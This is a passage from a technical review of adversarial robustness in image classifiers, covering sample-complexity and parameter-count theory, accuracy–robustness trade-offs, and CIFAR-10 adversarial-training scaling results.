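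A simple learning method multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results. The average, w, estimates θ, and the classifier predicts the sign of w · x. Suppose that d = 10,000, σ = 6 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. After a single training example, each entry of w equals the true value plus an error with a standard deviation of 6, so its sign is right only 57% of the time. But the classifier combines all 10,000 entries. On a new input, the score in favour of the right class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650, which gives a clean accuracy of 99.7%.

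If an attacker can change each number in the input by up to ε = 0.25, the best attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w, or about 12,100. The average score drops to −2,100, and robust accuracy is about 28%. The errors in w mostly cancel out on an ordinary input, but they add up under attack because a large entry in w helps the attacker whether or not it is correct.

Averaging over n examples divides the errors in w by √n. In 10,000 dimensions, two examples are enough to bring the average attacked score back above zero. In 100 million dimensions, with σ raised to 60 to match, one example still gives a clean accuracy of 99.7%, but bringing the average attacked score above zero takes about 150. Increasing the dimension d by a factor of 10,000 therefore increases the number of examples needed by a factor of about 100, in line with √d. Schmidt and colleagues proved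 that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for a robust error of 1%, for attack budgets ε up to 0.25.

With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning method has a robust error close to 50%, however much computation it uses. To prove this, the researchers chose θ at random. After n examples, the learner's best guess at each entry of θ has a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when n is much less than σ². If every guess is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the guesses from inputs of one class and add them to inputs of the other, and the learner can no longer tell the classes apart. The same change works against every learning method, so this model also produces attacks that transfer. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), later work extended the gap to attack budgets measured in other norms.

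But the gap depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every number in an unaltered input is +1 or −1. A classifier can first round each number to the nearer value, which undoes any change smaller than 1. One example is then enough for both clean and robust accuracy. A linear classifier can't round, and still needs far more examples to be robust. The handwritten digits in MNIST are almost purely black and white, and adding a rounding layer gave a network nearly the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1. The same layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

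Experiments support the theory's claim that robustness requires more data. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that fitted its training images even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving after far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. These results don't test the square-root formula itself, because real images don't come from the two bell-shaped clouds it assumes.

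### The law of robustness

A network must also be large enough to make use of its examples. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) relates a network's size to its Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If L is 2, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. A small L therefore limits how much any attacker can change the output by slightly altering the input.

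The law applies to n training examples with d-dimensional inputs and labels between −1 and 1, under three main assumptions. First, the network has p parameters of limited size, and its output changes smoothly as the parameters change. Second, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means the output of any smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. The uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere has this property, and so do mixtures of a limited number of such distributions. Third, the labels contain noise that cannot be predicted from the inputs, with an average variance v > 0.

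Suppose that a network's average squared error on the training data is at most v − γ, so that it has fitted part of the noise. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

L ≳ (γ/√v) × √(nd/p)

With n = 1,000 examples in d = 100 dimensions, a network with p = 1,000 parameters has √(nd/p) = 10. Reducing this factor to 1 takes 100,000 parameters, one for each number in the training inputs.

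The proof is a counting argument. If the labels are random, a function that fits them must output both +1 and −1 on a substantial share of the inputs. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L has outputs that are rarely that far from their average, and the chance that it fits all n labels is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent only about e^p meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

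Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about nd parameters can be enough. If the training inputs are far apart on a sphere, a function can have a smooth bump of the right height at each one and be zero everywhere else. Each bump takes d + 1 numbers to specify, so n(d + 1) parameters are enough to fit every label with a modest L. But a new input is usually far from all the training inputs, so the function outputs zero there whatever the correct label is. A smooth fit to the training data therefore doesn't ensure good robust accuracy on test data.

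### What the law implies for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. Researchers have adversarially trained networks with 267 million parameters on it, which is more than the law requires for L = 1. But the best networks in Salvatore and colleagues' sample had robust accuracies only a little above 70% at 8/255, so having more than nd parameters is at most a necessary condition for robustness.

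The figure of 154 million depends heavily on what counts as the dimension and what counts as data. One of Salvatore and colleagues' estimates put the effective dimension of natural images at only about 20. Researchers also often add synthetic images from a generative model to the training set.

| Choice of n and d | Examples (n) | Dimension (d) | nd | Do 267 million parameters exceed nd? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
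| Original images, all colour values | 50,000 | 3,072 | 154 million | Yes |
| Original images, effective dimension | 50,000 | 20 | 1 million | Yes |
| With 50 million synthetic images, all colour values | about 50 million | 3,072 | 154 billion | No |
| With 50 million synthetic images, effective dimension | about 50 million | 20 | 1 billion | No |

The law applies only if the network fits its training data below the noise level. Adding synthetic data greatly increases the network size the law would require, but a network that sees 50 million images may never fit them that closely, and then the law sets no limit on its smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early has the same effect.

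The constants that the formula leaves out also matter. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with an explicit constant. Its lower limit on L includes a factor of γ/512, and the parameter count is multiplied by a logarithmic factor of at least 3.9. On CIFAR-10, even with γ at its maximum of 1, this version rules out L < 1 only for networks with fewer than about 150 parameters. The true constant may give a much stronger limit, but the theorem establishes only how the limit scales with n, d and p, which is not enough to set a usable minimum size for a real network.

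A classifier also doesn't need L = 1 to resist a budget of 8/255. The colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range. If each image is centred and rescaled to a length of about 1, as in the law's standard examples, the largest permitted change is about 0.13 long. A classifier whose score falls from 1 to 0 over that distance has an L of about 8. The law then requires only nd/64 parameters, or 2.4 million, ignoring the hidden constants.

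Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real data, an exercise they called highly speculative. On MNIST, an earlier study had found that robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, with 14 million images, they assumed an effective dimension of about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. This gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in robustly trained networks at the time. They raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet because networks were too small. But they also cited an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would require only 560 million parameters, within the range already in use.

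Peter cites work on random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. By that work's sensitivity measure, these models remain non-robust however many parameters they have. Another type of model, related to very wide neural networks, becomes robust once p reaches about nd. A network's design and training method therefore determine whether it uses its capacity. Training a small network to copy a large one doesn't avoid the law, because the limit for the small network improves by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large one.

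### Extensions from 2026

Five papers from 2026 extend the law or connect model size and robustness in new settings. One of them, by Peter, relaxes the assumption that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which excludes distributions in which extreme values are relatively common. Peter proved that the same formula holds for many of these distributions as long as the parameter count, including its logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. The guarantee weakens for larger networks, and keeping L constant may take only about n√d parameters instead of nd. For CIFAR-10, n√d is about 2.8 million.

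The original law is awkward to apply to classifiers. A classifier's answer jumps from one class to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and halving all the scores behind the answer halves their Lipschitz constant without changing a single decision. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) use the average distance S from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. They proved that if a classifier's training error is at least γ below the lowest true error that any classifier in its class can achieve, then in high dimensions

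S ≲ (1/γ) × √(p/(nd))

so a large average distance again takes about nd parameters. With only as many parameters as examples, S is at most about 1/√d. The theorem covers finite sets of classifiers, with p standing for the logarithm of their number, and it still assumes isoperimetry. A network whose weights are 16-bit numbers belongs to such a set, with a logarithm of about 11 per weight. For infinite sets, the researchers proved a similar result with a different measure, based on how far apart a network's scores are. Because S is an average, even a classifier with a large S may have many inputs close to an error.

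*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer networks. A two-layer network with m neurons has about md parameters, so √(nd/p) becomes √(n/m), and keeping L constant requires about one neuron per example. Shmalo proved this up to a logarithmic factor for inputs drawn from a sphere or a bell curve, provided that each neuron's response is made of straight-line pieces, as in the common ReLU function. Where two pieces meet, the network's slope changes suddenly, but in a network with Lipschitz constant L it can change by at most 2L. This limits the number of different smooth functions that the network can represent, however large its weights are. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that break the law, so the result does not extend to three layers.

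The law concerns smoothness on training data, but users care about robust accuracy on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved a relation between the two. No model can have an average squared error below v on new data, whether under attack or not. If a model's training error is at most v − γ, an attacker who can move inputs by ε can raise it to at most (√(v − γ) + Lε)². The gap between robust test error and robust training error is therefore at least

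v − (√(v − γ) + Lε)²

With v = 0.25, γ = 0.09 and Lε = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0475. So a smooth model that has fitted noise will look more robust on its training data than it is.

The paper then derives a lower limit on L that grows as n^(1/d) for any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. This matches the limit that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* derives without assuming isoperimetry. A finer analysis, restricted to functions with small robust error, gives a limit that also depends on the attacker's budget. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so doubling the number of images would hardly change it. The n^(1/d) limit does not depend on the number of parameters, so it leaves open how large a network has to be for good robust accuracy on new data.

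Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They analysed a model with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different parts of a prompt. Each task is to predict a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The adversary does not alter individual inputs, but shifts the whole distribution of tasks by up to a distance ρ. The extra error is at most about

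C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N

where m is the size of each attention head, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. For a fixed tolerable error, the largest safe ρ grows at least as √m, so quadrupling the head size doubles it. Unlike the law of robustness, this is a guarantee that size helps, not a minimum size.

In simulated tasks, the safe distance grew as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. Tests on 21 pretrained language models with up to 7 billion parameters gave only qualitative support. One step in the theory also needs closer examination. The factor √(d/m) enters through the definition of a constant, but m does not appear in the formula that the optimal model computes or in the lemma on how sensitive its predictions are. Even if that step holds, the result applies to unfamiliar tasks, not to jailbreaks or altered images.

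### Can a classifier be both accurate and robust?

More data and parameters can't help if no classifier is both accurate and robust. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed such a task. The label y is again +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

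With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its expected value is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and it gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can shift this expected value from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 has almost no effect on x₁, which must change by more than 1 to flip its sign.

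Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't protect a classifier. In 5% of unattacked inputs, x₁ is wrong and the weak features are right, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four fifths of these inputs right by following the weak features. When an attacker reverses the weak features of a typical input, where x₁ is right, the result looks exactly like an input from the other class whose x₁ is wrong. The classifier therefore follows the weak features again and is wrong at least four fifths of the time. Typical inputs make up 95% of the total, so robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

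In general, if x₁ is right with probability q and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δq/(1 − q). For q = 0.95 this is 19δ:

| Clean accuracy | Maximum robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only x₁ achieves the result in the last row. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a standard type of linear classifier produces this rule, while ordinary training of the same classifier gives clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Unlimited data would not remove this conflict between clean and robust accuracy, because the task itself creates it.

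There are two arguments that real tasks are not like this. The first is that the conflict may come from a shortage of data. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the classifier that uses the true θ is both the most accurate and robust. With d = 10,000 and σ = 6, an attack at a budget of 0.25 lowers its average score only from 10,000 to 7,500, with a standard deviation of 600, so its accuracy is close to 100% with or without the attack. Enough data would therefore remove the conflict. Experiments by Tsipras and colleagues give some evidence against this for images. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it on the full datasets. Those datasets may still be too small for the conflict to disappear, so measurements with much larger synthetic datasets are a better test.

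The other reply is that image classification has a robust target function, meaning a correct rule whose answers don't change within the attacker's budget. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that images of different classes in standard datasets are far enough apart for such a rule to exist. If every pair of images from different classes is more than 2ε apart, a classifier can give any input the label of the nearest image in the dataset. A dataset image changed by up to ε is still closer to its original than to any image from another class, so its label stays the same. Accuracy and robustness are therefore compatible on those images, but a learner also has to label images it has never seen.

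Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that people seem to classify images both accurately and robustly. But they note that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. A robust classifier may therefore have to give up the last few points of benchmark accuracy, even if it could be accurate enough for most purposes.

### When a robust classifier is too hard to find

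Even if a robust classifier exists and there is enough data to identify it, finding it may take too much computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) showed that data need not be the main obstacle. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, the number of examples needed to pick out a good one grows only with the logarithm of N. With 2^100 candidates, the logarithm is about 69, so a modest number of examples is enough. But checking the candidates one by one would mean testing about 10^30 of them.

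To show that there is sometimes no shortcut, the researchers constructed a task in which two classes differ only in a few hidden, randomly chosen directions of a high-dimensional space, apart from one extra coordinate that reveals the label. In all the other directions, the data look like bell-shaped noise. Even in the hidden directions, many of the simple averages a learner might compute match those of noise. The extra coordinate makes ordinary classification easy, but an attacker can overwrite it with a small change, so a robust classifier has to use the hidden directions, where the two classes are far apart.

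Their proof covers algorithms that learn by statistical queries, which are requests for approximate averages over the data. Most known learning algorithms are of this kind, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks. Any such algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension, even if the answers are extremely precise. The proof does not cover algorithms that work from individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification, although the researchers believe the task is hard for them too.

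A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), covers every efficient algorithm but relies on cryptography. Its classifier must tell random strings of bits from the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. If the generator expands 500 bits into 1,000, it can produce at most 2^500 of the 2^1000 possible strings. Nearly every random string differs from all of these outputs in more than 10% of its bits. A classifier could therefore check whether a string lies within 5% of any output, and an attacker who flips fewer than 5% of the bits would almost never fool it. Computing this answer efficiently would break the generator, however, so the robust classifier exists but is infeasible to run.

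In a second version, the robust classifier is easy to run but hard to find. The generator depends on a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can quickly recognise the generator's output. The training data contain enough information to determine the primes, but no efficient learner can extract it if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds. This standard cryptographic assumption is that, without the primes, it is infeasible to tell which numbers are perfect squares modulo their product. Adding a coordinate that reveals the label again makes ordinary accuracy easy to achieve, while robust accuracy remains hard.

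Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs in autumn 2026 that the exponential time hypothesis is false, and that a simpler refutation followed within about a month. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Many results about the difficulty of other problems depended on it, but the results on robust classification don't. The limit for statistical queries needs no unproved assumption. The cryptographic versions require only that no polynomial-time algorithm breaks the generator, and a faster but still more-than-polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't provide one. Similarly, factoring algorithms that take less than exponential time have existed for decades without breaking the quadratic residuosity assumption, although a large quantum computer would break it by factoring quickly. *Computational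 Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) derives similar barriers from other cryptographic assumptions, which the refutation also leaves in place.

All of these tasks are artificial, and none of the proofs shows that recognising cats or refusing harmful requests is hard in the same way. Human vision suggests that a fairly robust image classifier can run on limited hardware, but it does not show that gradient descent can find one from labelled photographs.

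## Image classifiers: what larger-scale adversarial training gains and costs

Theory sets minimum amounts of data and parameters, but it doesn't predict how robust a real network becomes with more of both. Researchers have measured this mostly by adversarially training networks on CIFAR-10. The best robust accuracy on that dataset, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) asked how much higher it could go with more computing power.

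### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In this formula, x is a training image with label y, δ is a change to the image, f_θ is the network and L is the loss. S is the set of changes the threat model permits, in this case every change of at most 8/255. For a language model, S would be the permitted changes to the text.

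The maximum is the inner loop of the training. The weights stay fixed while an attack looks for the most damaging change to each image. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random permitted change and repeats this step:

δ ← proj_S(δ + α × sign(gradient of L with respect to δ))

Each step is a smaller version of the fast gradient sign method. It moves every value by α in the direction that increases the loss, and proj_S then brings any value that has gone over the budget back to the limit. Suppose a colour value is 100, the random start makes it 103, and increasing it keeps raising the loss. With a step size of 2, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 108, the highest value allowed, and stays there. Ten steps are more than enough to cross the permitted range, from 92 to 108.

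The minimum is the outer loop, in which the training algorithm adjusts the weights once to reduce the loss on the attacked images, then attacks new images. It can't reuse old attacks, because they were designed against weights that have since changed. PGD doesn't always find the true maximum, so the network learns to resist the changes PGD found, which may not be the worst ones.

The inner loop accounts for most of the computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures computation in forward passes, in which the network computes its output for an image. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes as much computation as about two forward passes if it includes the gradients for the weights, and one if the attack needs only the gradient for the image.

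| Part of one training iteration | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward and a backward pass | 0 | 20 |
| Output for the unaltered image, for use in the attack | 0 | 1 |
| Forward passes for the loss | 1 | 2 |
| Backward pass for the weights | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 27 |

Adversarial training with ten attack steps therefore takes about nine times as much compute as ordinary training. The last two steps take twice as much compute because the loss function, TRADES, uses both the original and the attacked image. TRADES adds the ordinary loss on the original image to β times the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. A larger β gives more weight to robustness and less to clean accuracy.

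### How much more computation helps

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. All were WideResNets, with between 36 million and 266 million parameters. WideResNets are image classifiers named by depth and width, so a WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. They also varied the loss function, the length of training and the number of attack steps, and trained some networks with a million extra synthetic images.

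The most expensive training runs used roughly 100 times as much computation as the cheapest. The researchers divided this range into 19 bins, took the most robust network from each, and fitted the formula

accuracy = C × FLOPs^α

They found C = 50.86 and α = 0.01, and the formula explained 76% of the variation. Ten times as much computation would then multiply robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02, raising 71% to less than 73%. They estimate that the electricity bill would be about nine times as high.

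Raising accuracy from 71% to 90% means multiplying it by 1.27, which would take about 10^10 times as much computation. This estimate is very uncertain because α is rounded to two decimal places. The factor would be about 10^7 if α were 0.015 and about 10^21 if it were 0.005. Even a 10^7-fold increase would be impractical.

The fit has other weaknesses. The best of the 320 networks reached only 60.14%, so any calculation that starts from 71% is outside the measured range. One of the training recipes had given 63.58% in an earlier study, but Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92% from it and could not explain the difference. They also had no confidence intervals, because they did not have the resources to repeat each run.

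The low exponent may partly reflect a shortage of data. The extra computation went into larger networks, longer training and more attack steps, but no network was trained on more than a million synthetic images. Networks trained with synthetic images gained more from extra computation than those trained without them. The researchers trained a separate model to predict robust accuracy from the training choices, and it relied most on the use of synthetic data, the loss function and the number of parameters.

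### A formula for model size, data and data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues used far more data. They generated up to 100 million synthetic images with each of several image generators and trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on them. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. Their generators ranged from 35.5 to 1.65. They fitted the loss under attack as

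L = A/N^0.24 + B′/D^0.23 + E′

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A = 6.69. The other two terms depend on image quality:

B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E′ remains no matter how large both become, though better images reduce it. A linear formula converts the loss L into robust accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

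The researchers fitted the formula to networks trained on images from four of the generator settings, and it also predicted the losses for two settings they had left out. It was less reliable for the worst images, which needed a more complicated formula.

The formula also showed that the previous best network, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for the amount of training data. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. Their fits suggest that, with high-quality images, network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate. A developer who wants a network that takes less computation to run can halve its size and reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation.

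Their largest network, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. It set a record of 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. For these values of N and D and an FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, and their total of 0.70 corresponds to an accuracy of about 73.7%. The formula is for a 40-step PGD attack, under which networks score about a point higher than under AutoAttack, so the prediction was about a point too low.

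The published constants also give predictions for larger budgets, if developers divide the computation between network size and data in the best way:

| Training computation (FLOPs) | Predicted accuracy, best available synthetic images (FID 1.65) | Predicted accuracy, perfect synthetic images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹, slightly less than the record network used | 73% | 78% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
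| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 24% of the loss that scale can still remove. Starting from the record network, the first tenfold increase would add about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy and the second about 1.8. The formula of Debenedetti and colleagues would give 1.7 points for the first increase, so the two studies' near-term predictions are roughly similar. The predictions diverge in the long run because that formula is a power law in accuracy, which would eventually pass 100%.

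The formula predicts that, at 10²¹ FLOPs, perfect generated images would add about as much accuracy as a hundredfold increase in computation. But no generator produces perfect images, and the FID 0 column extends the formula beyond the measured range.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect data. That is some 700 million times the computation used for their own record, and would occupy 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024 for about 3,000 years. According to the formula, the best use of that computation would be to train a network with about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images, each only 32 pixels wide.

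The figure of 10³⁰ is very sensitive to the estimated ceiling because 90% is so close to it. The researchers' more complicated formula puts the irreducible loss for perfect images at 0.52 instead of 0.48. With the same conversion, that lowers the ceiling to about 87%, so no amount of computation would reach 90%. Both formulas support the main conclusion that current methods can't reach 90% on CIFAR-10 with any realistic amount of computation.

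### Images that no longer match their labels

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, that the training method has a limit, or that some of the test images are impossible to classify correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues investigated the last possibility. Under AutoAttack, their record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of those images and rated their confidence in each answer. The three people then classified the original versions.

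People were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, although nobody had designed the attack to fool people. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network, for example seeing a dog in an image that originally showed a horse. The rest were too unclear to identify.

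Attacks on fragile networks usually add what looks like faint noise. An adversarially trained network relies more on features that people also use, so an attacker has to change those features to fool it. The altered image can then look like something else to people too. On images this small, a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to do this.

The benchmark counts an answer as wrong whenever it differs from the original label, so on the invalid images a network can be marked wrong for giving the same answer as people. If people had correctly identified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average score over the whole test would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues take the closeness of this score to the predicted ceiling of 90% as evidence that invalid images explain the ceiling.

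The match could also be partly a coincidence. The study had only three human participants, all from the research team, and the ceiling changes by three points depending on the formula. The network misclassified about 630 of these 2,629 images even without an attack, so some of the images that people failed on may have been hard to recognise before the attack.

The 90% figure measures how often people recognise images designed to fool one particular network, not how robust people are. The attack used that network's gradients, and an attack that could use a person's gradients would presumably find more damaging changes.

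Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%, so the gap between them stays at about 17 points. Invalid images put a perfect score out of reach, but they don't explain why the network does worse than people. The list of invalid images also depends on the network, because the attack would change the images differently for another network. A corrected benchmark would need either people to recheck the images for each new network or an attack that produces only images that still match their labels.

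The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the ten-step attack used in training changed one image of a horse so that it could show either a horse or a dog. The network is still trained to label it a horse. The researchers suggest removing such images from the training data too, but did not measure how much this would help.

### The record since 2024

Two later results have passed 73.71%. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 74.97% with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. Earlier vision transformers trained to be robust on CIFAR-10 had done worse than WideResNets. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on too few images, so they added 50 million synthetic ones.

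The other result came from a change made after training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, modified the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues. If a value inside the network is close to its average over the training images, the modified network replaces it with that average. With an average of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, for example, everything from 0.3 to 0.7 becomes 0.5, so changes an attacker makes within that range have no effect. The modification raised robust accuracy to 75.28%.

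| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 267 million | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse (2024) | 366 million | 93.63% | 75.28% |
| Large vision transformer (2025) | 302 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 75.28% figure warrants more caution than the others. Where the modified network is flat, its gradient is zero, so an attack that follows gradients can miss a damaging change. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this. They report that black-box attacks, which don't need gradients, also succeeded less often after the modification, and that an adaptive attack reduced robust accuracy only slightly. Some of the gain is therefore probably real, but a better adaptive attack could lower the figure.

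*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the RobustBench leaderboard and reports that 75.28% was still the best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 in July 2026. The newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so progress may be slow partly because researchers have moved on to other problems, as well as because this one is hard.

Both results are compatible with the 2024 prediction but barely test it, because they are far below the ceiling and neither came from simply enlarging a WideResNet. The vision transformer does allow a rough check of the formula's slope. Wu and colleagues' large version reached 72.17% with 2,000 epochs of training (rounds of 50,000 images) and 74.97% with 10,000. If every image the network saw is counted as new, the formula predicts about 70.6% and 73.1%. Both scores are higher than predicted, but longer training added 2.8 points, close to the predicted 2.5.

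A better architecture therefore seems to have raised the whole curve by about two points without making it much steeper. Two measurements can't establish this firmly, especially since the network saw each synthetic image several times, while the formula assumes every image is new. If the curve did rise, the ceiling could be higher for vision transformers than for WideResNets, though it would still be below 100% if attacks keep producing invalid images.

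MeanSparse added 1.6 points and needed only one extra pass over the training images to compute the averages. According to the formula, the same gain from scale would take about four times the training computation. This fits the advice of Bartoldson and colleagues to look for better algorithms and architectures instead of relying on larger training runs.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

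Studies of robust networks usually report the networks' clean accuracy but not what a standard network would have scored. Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, and the table gives it in percentage points. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to the best standard network | Gap to a standard network with the same or a similar architecture |
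|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself, because the best standard networks often have newer designs and more training data. But for about half of the networks, Bunzel found no published result for the exact architecture and used a related one. With exact matches only, the four gaps are 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points. These may still understate the loss, because many robust networks trained on extra images that the standard networks did not have. Only two of the 184 networks with a match did better than the standard version, each by about 0.4 points.

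These averages include networks from as early as 2018, and the loss in clean accuracy has since shrunk. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best standard network. The corresponding gap is still 13 points on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100.

The network with the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, about 13 times the 0.5% that the best standard network misclassifies. Someone who rarely faces an attacker would be accepting many more everyday errors for protection they seldom need. Combining networks can narrow this gap in accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, the system that comes closest to the best standard network, 4.3 points behind, mixes the answers of a robust classifier with those of a standard one.

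Part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from a shortage of data, which is one theoretical explanation for the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Wu and colleagues trained the same medium-sized vision transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, it reached 77% clean accuracy and 57% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine synthetic images for every real one, it reached 94% and 74%. The added data raised both substantially, so the task itself did not force a trade-off between them at the lower levels.

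Developers can still trade clean accuracy for robustness, but doing so gained little when Wu and colleagues varied β, the weight on robustness in the TRADES loss. Increasing β from 2 to 6 reduced clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.2% to 70.7%, after peaking at 71.3% at β = 3. In earlier work a WideResNet had done best at β = 5, so part of the loss of accuracy in the survey may come from settings that did not suit the network.

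### Scaling without adversarial training

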